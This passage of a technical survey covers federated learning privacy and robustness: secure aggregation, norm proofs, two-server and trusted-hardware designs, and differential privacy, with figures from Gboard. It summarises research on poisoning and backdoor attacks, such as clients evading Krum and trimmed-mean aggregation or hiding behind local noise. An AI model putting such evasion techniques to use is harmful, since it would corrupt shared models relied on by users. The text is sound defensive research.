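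Altering the model is most useful to an attacker who controls the model's parameters but not the software on the device. A company that writes the client's app has an easier option, since it could program the app to upload the data directly. Fowl and colleagues give the example of a service that lets outside organisations train their own models on other people's phones. A customer of that service could submit an altered model but couldn't make the phones send raw data. An outside coordinator that supplies models to a hospital network running its own audited software is in a similar position.

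An operator that alters the model also runs a greater risk of being caught than a passive observer, because any client could save the model it received and show it to an expert later. This risk might deter a large company more than a short-lived one. But it is a deterrent only if somebody checks, and a phone's owner has neither the tools nor any reason to inspect a keyboard's model. Trusted hardware of the kind Gboard now uses can reduce the need for such checks.

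The researchers demonstrated these attacks in controlled experiments rather than against real users, so the results show what a malicious server could do but don't measure how often one has tried.

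## Does hiding individual updates from the server protect users?

Source inference, the passive mGAN-AI attack and most gradient inversion by a server depend on reading a single client's update. Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates, so secure aggregation can hide each one behind random masks that cancel out when the server adds the updates together.

### Masks that cancel

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed such a protocol for phones. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number. One client adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed value, like the hours on a clock, so a masked update is equally likely to be any number in the range.

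Suppose three clients hold the updates 12, 30 and 7, and numbers wrap around at 100:

| Client | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Sent to server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +41 | +85 | | 38 |
| B | 30 | −41 | | +23 | 12 |
| C | 7 | | −85 | −23 | 99 |
| Sum | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

The three masked numbers add up to 149, which wraps around to 49, the correct sum. A real update has one number for every parameter, so each pair of clients agrees on a short secret and expands it into a mask as long as the update.

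Phones often drop out. If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server is left with 38 + 12 = 50, which still contains the masks that A and B share with C. To allow for this, every client beforehand splits the key that generates its masks into shares and gives one to each of the others. Rebuilding the key takes a certain number of shares, and fewer reveal nothing about it. The remaining clients send the server their shares of C's key, and the server rebuilds the key, computes the two masks and subtracts them. This gives 50 − 85 − 23 = −58, which wraps around to 42, the sum of A's and B's updates.

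This recovery step can expose C's update if C's message was only late. The server then has both the masked update and the masks, so it can recover C's update, since 99 + 85 + 23 wraps around to 7. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and distributes shares of that too. For each client, the server may request the shares that remove either the pairwise masks or the private mask, and honest clients never reveal both.

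The number of shares needed to rebuild a secret must exceed half the number of clients if the server is honest-but-curious. Bonawitz and colleagues raise this minimum to two thirds if the server may lie about who has dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some phones. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks.

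The set-up is still vulnerable because phones usually can't contact each other directly. The server passes on their keys, so an active server could substitute its own keys and impersonate the other clients. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk because the code for the key exchange is small enough for outsiders to audit.

### What the sum still reveals

Bonawitz and colleagues note that when phones train a language model with secure aggregation, the server can still learn that one or more clients typed a word, but not which ones. The server therefore learns about as much from the updates as a client that takes part in every round. In small groups, such a client can recover other clients' sentences word for word.

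The protection also depends on who takes part in each round. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a federation of pharmaceutical companies that uses secure aggregation. A malicious member could still discover that some company had trained on a certain sample, but not which one, as long as every company joined every round. If one company missed a round and the signs of the sample disappeared, the others could guess that the sample came from that company.

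A server that controls some of the clients can subtract their updates from the sum. If it controls 99 of 100 clients, this leaves only the real client's update. Secure aggregation also does not limit what the finished model reveals, as *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) points out about a joint analysis of donors' cells.

### Does leakage shrink as more clients join?

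Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, studied how much information about one client remains in the sum. They measured it by mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose *N* clients each send one gradient computed on *B* examples. Elkordy and colleagues prove that the leakage per round is at most

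*Cr* / ((*N* − 1)*B*) + (*r*/2) log(*N* / (*N* − 1))

where *r* is the number of independent directions in which a client's gradient varies and *C* is a constant. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, because the other clients' updates act as noise. With *r* = 1,000, the second term falls from 52.7 for ten clients to 5.0 for 100.

The bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds a client joins. All else being equal, it is about 35,000 times as high for a hospital that joins 100 rounds with nine other clients as for a phone that joins two rounds of 6,500 clients each.

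The proof assumes IID data and a simple form of randomness in the gradients, so it doesn't cover many common neural networks. But in experiments with 2 to 50 clients, the estimated leakage fell as clients were added, including with non-IID data and several local training steps. With more than 20 clients that each sent a single gradient, the estimated leakage was below 2% of the information in a batch of 32 MNIST images and below 5% for CIFAR-10.

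These percentages can make the leakage seem safer than it is. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that a CIFAR-10 picture contains about 1,400 bits of information, so 5% of a batch of 32 is about 2,200 bits. In principle, a leak of that size could describe one picture completely and reveal nothing about the other 31. They also report less than 0.1% leakage for federated averaging, but that figure is so low mainly because they compare the leak with a client's whole dataset instead of a single batch.

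### Why an average is not a guarantee

Mutual information averages over all the data a client might hold, so it can be low even when rare but severe leaks are possible. Suppose a client has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding a 10,000-bit record that the sum would expose completely, and otherwise the sum reveals nothing. The average leakage is only about 10 bits, but a client that does hold the record has all 10,000 bits exposed. A worst-case guarantee such as differential privacy has to cover that client too.

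Elkordy and colleagues give a similar counterexample. Three of four clients send updates whose last quarter is all zeros, so the last quarter of the sum is exactly the fourth client's values. In a language model, this could happen if only one phone's text contained a certain word. They consider such cases unlikely in practice.

In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, three of the same researchers (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) later showed that a worst-case guarantee requires the other clients' updates to vary in every direction in which one client's update could change. They concluded that this almost never happens in deep learning, because the models have so many parameters, and that the system still has to add noise.

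Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested the worst case. An honest-but-curious server had to decide which of two candidate updates a client had sent, using only a single sum of the clients' updates. The server searched thousands of simulated updates for the pair easiest to tell apart. With 60 to 90 clients training a small model on census records, it could keep both its false positive and false negative rates as low as 0.5%.

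The explanation lies in the number of parameters. Each parameter gives the server a little more evidence, while each extra client adds noise. If a client may send any update up to a certain size, the gap between the two most different updates, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is at least

2√(*d*/*n*)

for *d* parameters and *n* other clients. Ngo and colleagues' digit classifier had 7,850 parameters, so with 89 other clients the gap is at least 18.8. Reducing it to 1 would take at least 31,400 clients.

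This test is demanding because a real server seldom has just two candidates, and telling them apart is much easier than reconstructing unknown data. The result is so far compatible with Elkordy and colleagues' finding that average leakage falls as more clients join. Having many clients makes it harder to extract a typical client's data but doesn't guarantee that every client is safe.

### A server that can't see updates can't inspect them

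Masks also hide poisoned updates. If client C in the earlier example sends 50 instead of 7, the server receives 42 instead of 99, and both look like random numbers. The sum rises from 49 to 92, but the server can't identify which client caused the rise. A malicious client can also use the wrong masks, which don't cancel, making the sum meaningless.

Most defences against poisoning are designed for a server that can see individual updates. In Khan and colleagues' classification, most operate at the server before it combines the updates. Krum has to compare whole updates, and the median has to sort their values, so neither can run on masked numbers. Hiding updates to protect clients from the server therefore appears to leave the model exposed to poisoning by clients.

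### Proving that an update is small

Norm clipping is easier to reconcile with secrecy, because its limit applies to each update separately. The client first sends a commitment, a kind of sealed envelope that hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the hidden update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it.

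One way to do this relies on the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, while a negative number never is. To prove that an update *x* has length at most *M*, the client finds whole numbers *a*₁ to *a*₄ such that

*M*² = ‖*x*‖² + *a*₁² + *a*₂² + *a*₃² + *a*₄²

For the update (3, −2, 1) and *M* = 5, the squared length is 14, which leaves 11 of the allowed 25, and 11 is 9 + 1 + 1 + 0. The update (6, 0, 1) has a squared length of 37, so the squares would have to add up to −12, which is impossible. The client proves that the equation holds while keeping all the numbers hidden. It must also prove that the numbers are small enough not to wrap around, since a cheating client could otherwise make the equation appear to hold.

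In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) added proofs to secure aggregation that each update's length is within a limit. They set the limit at 1.5 times the median length, which requires clients to reveal the lengths of their updates. The limit stopped model replacement by one client in a single round. When one malicious client took part in every round, a backdoor for common inputs succeeded less than 10% of the time. But a backdoor for rare inputs reached 50% success after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

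*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that can enforce more complex checks, in which clients verify one another's updates. Each client splits its update and a proof into shares for the others, who check the proof together without seeing the update. If up to ten clients may be malicious, rebuilding an update takes any 11 of its shares, so the malicious clients can't do it on their own. The server compares the results from different groups, so false reports can't exclude an honest client.

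The system can run any check on a single update that uses only public information, such as a comparison with a public reference. It cannot run Krum or the median, because they compare private updates with each other. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a model trained on MNIST was as accurate as one trained without poisoning, and each round took 2.4 seconds.

The systems also differ in what happens when a check fails. If the server has to abandon the round, one malicious client can block training indefinitely. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, compare several designs, including two versions of ACORN, a 2023 system by Bell and colleagues. For *ℓ* parameters, *n* clients and a committee of *C* helpers, the approximate growth in cost is:

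| System | Permitted checks | After a failed check | Message rounds | Client's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Any check on one update | Removes the update | 4 | *ℓn*² |
| RoFL | Size | Abandons the round | 6 | *ℓ* log *n* |
| ACORN-detect | Size | Abandons the round | 7 | *ℓ* log *n* |
| ACORN-robust | Size | Removes the update | 6 + log *n* | *ℓ* log *n* + log² *n* |
| Armadillo | Size | Removes the update | 3 | *ℓ* + *C* |

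(Lycklama and colleagues write that RoFL's server discards an invalid update, but Ma and colleagues classify it as having to abandon the round.)

EIFFeL's computation grows fastest with the number of clients. Going from 100 clients to 1,000 multiplies each client's work by about 100. ACORN-robust takes much less computation, but Ma and colleagues estimate that it usually needs up to 9 to 13 message rounds with 500 to 2,000 clients. More rounds mean more waiting and more dropouts. If 1% of phones drop out in each round, a protocol with 20 rounds loses about a fifth of them.

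Armadillo avoids the long exchange but requires more work from each client. For a model with about 16,000 parameters, creating the proofs took nearly 15 seconds on one core of a recent Apple laptop chip, and the client uploaded 660 kilobytes. An unprotected update with 16 bits per parameter would be about 33 kilobytes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, creating the proofs for a model with a million parameters would take about 15 minutes per round. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and say it isn't meant for large language models.

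### What size proofs leave open

A valid proof shows only that an update is within the size limit, so a client can train on mislabelled data and still produce one. Attacks such as A Little Is Enough and Min-Max already keep their updates close to those of honest clients, so a size check may not exclude them.

The proofs also complicate the argument for privacy. The RoFL and ACORN-detect papers claim that their systems protect clients even from a malicious server. Ma and colleagues object that neither claim has a formal proof, and that the usual proof technique fails because it requires changing certain random values after the fact, which a binding commitment doesn't allow. The systems may still be secure. Ma and colleagues' own system, Armadillo, has a privacy proof only for an honest-but-curious server, and they describe how a malicious one could trick a helper into revealing its share of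 an honest client's key.

A server might also collude with a poisoning client and let an oversized update through. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ignore this possibility because the server normally wants a good model. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) presents a newer design that relies on the server to check each update's size and assumes that the server doesn't collude with clients. An extension removes this assumption by having clients prove the size of their updates instead.

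### Splitting trust between two servers

Two servers can check updates more cheaply than one, provided they don't share what they receive. Each client splits its update into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each server. With numbers wrapping around at 100 again, the three updates might split like this:

| Client | Update | To server 1 | To server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 57 | 55 |
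| B | 30 | 81 | 49 |
| C | 7 | 26 | 81 |
| Sum | 49 | 64 | 85 |

*ELSA*, a 2023 system by Rathee and colleagues, uses two servers to protect against malicious participants. Each client splits its update into two numbers and sends one to each server. Before adding a client's numbers to their totals, the servers can jointly check that its update is within the size limit without either of them seeing it. They publish only their totals, which combine to give the sum of the updates. If the arithmetic wraps around at 100, for example, totals of 64 and 85 give 49. Dropouts cause little trouble because the servers can leave out any client whose two numbers haven't both arrived.

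Privacy depends entirely on the two servers not combining their numbers, because together those numbers reveal every update. Ma and colleagues write that a company running both servers can rarely isolate them properly, while involving an outside operator adds engineering work and risk. Industry has therefore consistently used one server. A consortium of hospitals may find it easier to use two, because two members that don't fully trust each other could run one server each.

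### Letting hardware do the inspection

Trusted execution environments resolve the conflict more directly. Clients encrypt their updates so that only a program inside the protected part of the processor can read them. That program can run Krum, FLTrust or any other rule on the individual updates and release only the result. Elkordy and colleagues note that such systems are meant to guarantee, as secure aggregation is, that the operator learns only the combined update.

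Clients need a way to check which program will read their data. The processor signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and a phone can withhold its data unless the fingerprint matches a known one. Outsiders can check what the program does only if the operator also publishes source code that produces the same fingerprint.

Google already uses trusted hardware for Gboard. The hardware runs the training itself, not just the aggregation, so phones don't produce updates that an attacker could tamper with. But users have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and a hardware flaw could expose far more than the sum of users' updates.

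### Which attackers does each design stop?

| Design | Honest-but-curious server | Active server | Poisoning client | Curious client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Sees only the sum | Can alter the model or impersonate clients | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| With size proofs | Sees the sum and sometimes update sizes | Can still alter the model | Limited in size, not content | Not stopped |
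| Two servers | Sees only the sum, unless the servers collude | Can't read updates alone, but may be able to alter the model | Limited by whatever the servers check | Not stopped |
| Trusted hardware | Sees only what the program releases | Can't secretly change the program | Limited by any rule the program can run | Not stopped |

Pasquini and colleagues showed that an active server can defeat even perfect secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. Size proofs don't prevent this, because the victim's update is honest and may be normal in size. A second server helps only if it also checks which model the clients receive. Trusted hardware can prevent the attack only if the protected program controls which model each client receives as well as the aggregation.

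No design in the table protects against a curious client, because every client receives the shared model. A client can send poisoned updates and watch how the shared model changes to test whether others hold a certain record, and it can do this while keeping its updates within a size limit. Reducing what these clients learn requires changing the shared model, for example by adding noise to the updates.

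## Can differential privacy limit both leakage and poisoning?

Differential privacy (DP) limits what a curious client can learn from the shared model by adding enough random noise that no single contribution has much effect on the model. The same noise might also limit poisoning, because a poisoner needs its contribution to affect the model.

Under (ε, δ)-DP, changing one unit of data makes any training outcome at most exp(ε) times as likely, except for rare outcomes allowed by the small number δ. The unit is one record in record-level DP and one client's whole dataset in user-level DP.

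### What ε lets an attacker infer

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person's phone took part in training, which is odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, seeing the finished model multiplies these odds by the probability of getting that model with the phone's data divided by the probability of getting it without that data. Leaving δ aside, user-level DP caps this ratio at exp(ε). With ε = 1, the cap is about 2.7, so the odds rise to at most about 2.7 to 99.

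| ε | Highest possible certainty, starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 17% | 95% |
| 9 | 98.8% | 99.99% |

These are upper bounds, and the results of a real attack may fall well below them. They also limit only what the phone's own data add to an attacker's knowledge. If a model has learned from millions of other people which words usually follow one another, an attacker can apply that knowledge to the phone's owner too, whatever the value of ε.

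Kato and colleagues' figures showed that a record-level guarantee gives little protection to a client with many records. User-level DP is much more demanding because the model must be nearly the same even if all of a client's data are removed.

### Clip, average, add noise

DP-FedAvg adapts federated averaging to give a user-level guarantee. Each round works as follows:

1. The server picks *n* clients at random and sends them the model.
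2. Each client trains as usual, then shortens its update *u*ₖ to a length of at most *C*.
3. The server adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *zC* to every parameter, and divides by *n*.
4. The server applies the result and works out how much privacy the training has used so far. It stops once the total reaches a set limit.

In symbols,

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + (1/*n*) [Σₖ *u*ₖ · min(1, *C*/‖*u*ₖ‖) + noise]

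In the earlier ten-client example, one client sent −5.90 and the other nine sent updates that added up to 0.90. With *C* = 0.15, clipping turns −5.90 into −0.15, so the average is 0.075 instead of −0.50. With *z* = 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.015. All clients count equally, so a client cannot increase its influence by claiming to hold more examples.

Including more phones in each round allows stronger privacy with little loss of accuracy. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues at Google compared rounds of 500 phones and *z* = 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and *z* = 7. Both averages contained the same amount of noise, about 0.001*C* per parameter, and the models were about equally accurate. But with 6,500 phones, the noise was 13 times as large relative to what any one phone could contribute.

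In DP-FedAvg, the server adds the noise, so clients have to trust it with their unprotected updates. In local DP, each client adds noise before sending its update. This protects clients from the server too, but if each of the *n* clients adds as much noise as the server would have, the average contains √*n* times as much noise, or 81 times as much for 6,500 phones.

Weak local noise may protect very little. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) used updates to Gboard's next-word model to recover words that people had typed, and found that adding local noise did not prevent this. A strong user-level guarantee would have ruled out such recovery, so the noise must have been too weak to provide one.

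### Does mGAN-AI violate differential privacy?

Wang and colleagues say in their INFOCOM 2019 paper that their attack does not violate differential privacy (DP). They describe DP as a guarantee that hides whether a given sample was in the training set, and their generator can imitate a client's images without revealing this.

Record-level DP can hide a single record without hiding a property that many records share. Suppose a victim holds 100 tilted digits, and each pushes the same parameter up by 0.10. Their average push is 0.10, and removing one digit changes it by only 0.001. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would hide any single digit but leave the tilt obvious.

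The remark is wrong for user-level DP. A client without tilted digits wouldn't have produced the push of 0.10, so user-level DP has to hide all of it. Equal protection would require noise 100 times as large. A user-level guarantee with a small ε therefore covers a trait that all of a client's data share.

Who adds the noise also matters. The server in mGAN-AI reads each update as it arrives, so noise that the server adds afterwards can't protect the victim from the server. To defend against this attack, either the client must add user-level noise, or a method such as secure aggregation must prevent the server from reading individual updates.

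Wang and colleagues also argue that a model converges only with a loose privacy budget, though they report no experiments with DP. Later tests by Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, support this claim for small groups. Ten clients trained a gender classifier on photographs while an attacker tried to infer the race of people in one client's pictures. With user-level noise at ε = 4.7, the classifier was only 57% accurate. At ε = 8.1 it reached 83%, but the attack's score fell only from 87% to 85%. Local record-level noise didn't stop the attack either.

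### Why the same noise limits poisoning

The exp(ε) limit applies whatever the client's data are, so it also covers a malicious client. Suppose that, without an attacker, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that makes a certain error. If one client then tries to plant that error, user-level DP limits the chance to exp(ε) times 1%, again leaving δ aside. With *k* malicious clients, the factor becomes exp(*k*ε):

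| ε | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 5 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 12% | no limit |
| 1 | 2.7% | 7.4% | no limit | no limit |
| 3 | 20% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives more than 100%, so the guarantee provides no useful bound. Clipping still restricts the attackers, because *k* malicious clients can add at most *kC*/*n* to the average in one round. With Gboard's *z* of 7, seven phones pushing in the same direction can shift the average by one standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Over many rounds, their pushes add up, while independent noise partly cancels out.

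All this assumes that malicious clients can't avoid the clipping. Xu and colleagues describe a Gboard system in which each phone clips its own update, and they state the privacy guarantee only for well-behaved clients. A hacked phone could skip the clipping, and under secure aggregation the server wouldn't detect that the update was too large unless the phone had to prove the update's size.

### What experiments found

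Naseri and colleagues tested both kinds of noise against a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. Each round included 24 of the 2,400 clients, and one of those 24 was malicious. The attacker changed one pixel in its pictures and labelled them all as 0.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Clipping to length 5 | about 90% | 37% |
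| Clipping to length 3 | about 90% | 7% |
| Clipping to length 5, a little noise | about 90% | 16% |
| Local DP, ε = 7.5 | 82% | 47% |
| Local DP, ε = 3 | 62% | 10% |
| Server-side DP, ε = 8 | 83% | 38% |
| Server-side DP, ε = 3 | 78% | 6% |

(For local DP at ε = 3, the paper gives the accuracy as 62% in some places and 69% in another.)

They conclude that DP defends better than clipping alone or with a little noise. But on these digits, clipping to a length of 3 worked almost as well as the best DP setting and reduced accuracy far less. DP had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10, where server-side noise at ε = 2.8 cut a backdoor's success from 90% to 8%, compared with 26% for clipping alone. On Reddit comments from 51,548 users, three planted phrases still succeeded 39% to 50% of the time at ε = 1.2.

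The stated ε doesn't really apply to these attackers, because its calculation assumes that the server picks clients at random, while the experiment put an attacker in every round. The results therefore show how well clipping and noise work in practice, but they don't show what the privacy guarantee covers.

More attackers weakened the protection, as the theory predicts. When 10 of 100 clients were malicious and every client joined every round, the digit backdoor still had a 20% success rate under server-side DP at ε = 3.

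Noise was much better than clipping at preventing membership inference. Four clients trained a model on CIFAR-100, and one of them used gradient ascent to find out which pictures the others held:

| Defence | Model accuracy | Malicious client's accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 75% |
| Clipping | 81% | 74% |
| Local DP, ε = 8.6 | 68% | 55% |
| Server-side DP, ε = 5.8 | 69% | 52% |

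In theory, an attacker could be right up to 99.7% of the time at ε = 5.8, so the noise protected clients from this attack far better than the guarantee requires. It may not protect them as well from other attacks. In Yue and colleagues' reconstruction tests, local noise sometimes lowered the attacker's error.

### Local noise as cover for poisoners

Local DP can hide malicious updates among noisy honest ones, a problem that server-side noise doesn't create. Suppose nine honest clients send updates between 0.07 and 0.13. An update of −0.50 is easy to spot, but if each honest client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, their updates will typically range from about −0.6 to 0.8, and −0.50 looks normal. The server can't tell which clients added the required noise. Naseri and colleagues found that when honest clients added noise and attackers didn't, a backdoor could work even better than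 it did without DP.

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied untargeted attacks on three local DP methods. Two of 20 clients were malicious, and the server took a plain average. In one method, clients clip the gradient of every record and add noise at each training step. The attackers trained to increase the loss, but clipped and added noise like the other clients. The error rose from 5% to 85% on MNIST, and from 37% to 61% for a larger network on CIFAR-10. When the attackers skipped the clipping and noise, the CIFAR-10 error rose to 90%.

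Clipping failed to contain the attack partly because it applied to each record's gradient instead of the client's final update, so an attacker could train for longer than honest clients and send a much larger update.

Robust aggregation helped, but not against attackers who adapted to it. Against Multi-Krum, these attackers placed their updates as close to the centre of the honest updates as the nearest honest one. When 10% of clients were malicious, they noticeably damaged the model in two of the three methods, and at 15% they raised its error above 60%. Against the trimmed mean, the attackers kept every parameter within the range the server would accept, and 15% of clients were enough to raise the error on MNIST to as much as 90%. The attackers could see everything the honest clients sent, including the noise.

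Wang, Tong and colleagues found that stronger privacy made the attacks easier. At ε = 0.75, 5% to 10% of clients were enough for a highly effective attack, even with a robust aggregation rule. The study compared noise levels with one another, but not with training without noise. Because strong noise damages a model by itself, the tests don't show how much of the extra error came from noise hiding the attacks. Most of the experiments also used weak privacy guarantees, with ε at 13 for MNIST and 85 for CIFAR-10 in two of the methods, so unusually strong privacy doesn't explain the attacks' success.

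If the server can't judge noisy updates, clients could judge the resulting model instead. *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) combines local DP with a system where clients test each new model on their own data and raise an alarm if it performs badly. This could reveal a fall in accuracy, but probably not a backdoor triggered by inputs that honest clients don't have.

### The cost of privacy and robustness together

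Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy a system must give up to have both local privacy and protection against poisoners. They consider *n* clients with *m* records each, of which *f* are malicious, with *f* below *n*/2. The model has *d* parameters, and *G* measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. The server is honest-but-curious, and each honest client protects its records from everyone else, including the server. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error must then be at least in proportion to

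*d* / (ε²*nm*²) + (*f*/*n*) · 1 / (ε²*m*²) + (*f*/*n*) · *G*²

| Term | What causes the error |
|---|---|
| *d* / (ε²*nm*²) | Privacy, even if every client is honest |
| (*f*/*n*) · *G*² | Poisoners, even without privacy |
| (*f*/*n*) · 1 / (ε²*m*²) | Requiring both at once |

Halving ε quadruples both terms that contain it, and doubling every client's data cuts them to a quarter. Neither change affects the *G*² term, so non-IID data remain a problem however much data each client has.

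With a suitable aggregation rule, requiring resistance to poisoning as well as differential privacy adds only *f*/*d* times the error that privacy alone causes, where *f* is the number of malicious clients and *d* is the number of model parameters. For a digit classifier with 7,850 parameters and two malicious clients, the added error is about 1/3,900 of the error from privacy alone. For the median and similar rules, the best known upper bound on the combined error is *d* times higher. Allouah and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this increase. It checks every possible group of *n* − *f* clients, where *n* is the total number of clients, and averages the updates from the group whose updates agree best. The number of groups to check rises from 4,845 with 20 clients, four of them malicious, to more than 10²⁰ with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious.

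The proofs also have narrow conditions. The lower bound is for a simple task, estimating an average, and the full version requires a very small ε, about 0.02 for ten clients with 1,000 records each. However, the term for requiring both privacy and robustness holds for any ε below 1. Allouah and colleagues prove that their algorithm matches the bound for smooth, strongly convex losses, which ordinary neural networks don't have.

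Even so, the result is more encouraging than an earlier conjecture. According to Allouah and colleagues, Guerraoui and colleagues suggested in 2021 that combining the two protections was impractical because larger models would need more examples in each training step. That analysis used a stricter definition of robustness than necessary. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) still warns that larger models need either weaker privacy or more participants to maintain their accuracy.

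Privacy and robustness conflict only when clients do not trust the server. Allouah and colleagues note that the two support each other if clients trust the server and only need protection from people who see the finished model. This fits the experiments, in which noise added by the server weakened backdoors, while noise added by clients could help poisoners.

### The guarantees on Google's keyboard

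Google's Gboard is an example of user-level DP with millions of clients. By 2023, all of its neural next-word models had a DP guarantee, and Google required one for every future neural language model in the app. The guarantee applies to each device, so it is weaker for someone who types on two phones.

Phones take part in training only when they are idle and charging, so Google can't sample them at random as DP-FedAvg requires. Google instead uses DP-FTRL, which makes each phone wait a set time before taking part again. DP-FTRL also correlates the noise between rounds, so that the noise added in each round cancels some of the noise from earlier ones.

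Google reports its guarantees in zCDP, a different measure of privacy in which a smaller number, *ρ*, also means stronger protection. These are some of Xu and colleagues' next-word models:

| Language | Estimated phones | Minimum wait | Most rounds any phone joined | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 48 hours | 8 | 1.86 |
| German | 3.24 million | 48 hours | 4 | 0.48 |
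| English (US) | 13 million | 48 hours | 7 | 1.31 |
| English (US), secure aggregation | 15 million | 144 hours | 2 | 0.25 |

By the usual (ε, δ) measure, ε for the models that re-rank suggested words ranged from 5.13 for Russian to 9.56 for Portuguese in Portugal, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The noise reduced accuracy only slightly at this scale. In live tests, both US English models performed about as well as the earlier model without differential privacy.

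Better ways of correlating the noise have since strengthened the privacy guarantees. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that one such improvement reduced *ρ* from 0.52 to 0.24 for a production model, with all other settings unchanged. The paper's own method gives similar results and needs less memory.

In Google's newest system, which Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, phones upload their encrypted data before training starts. The server can then give every phone the same number of turns and space them as far apart as possible. Daly and colleagues report that Gboard models now train faster and reach better accuracy, with smaller privacy budgets than under the old system. For example, a model with *ρ* = 0.22 would have an ε of no more than about 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, using the standard conversion ε ≤ *ρ* + 2√(*ρ* ln(1/δ)).

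In the worst case, an ε of 4.7 would let an attacker who starts out 1% sure that a phone took part become 53% sure. If a backdoor had a 0.1% chance of arising by accident, one malicious phone could raise that to 11%, and with two the guarantee sets no limit on the chance. In practice, a few phones among thousands would have far less influence, because clipping happens on the protected hardware that runs the training, where a hacked phone can't skip it. Outsiders can also read the training program and check that it adds the promised noise, which they couldn't do with the old system.
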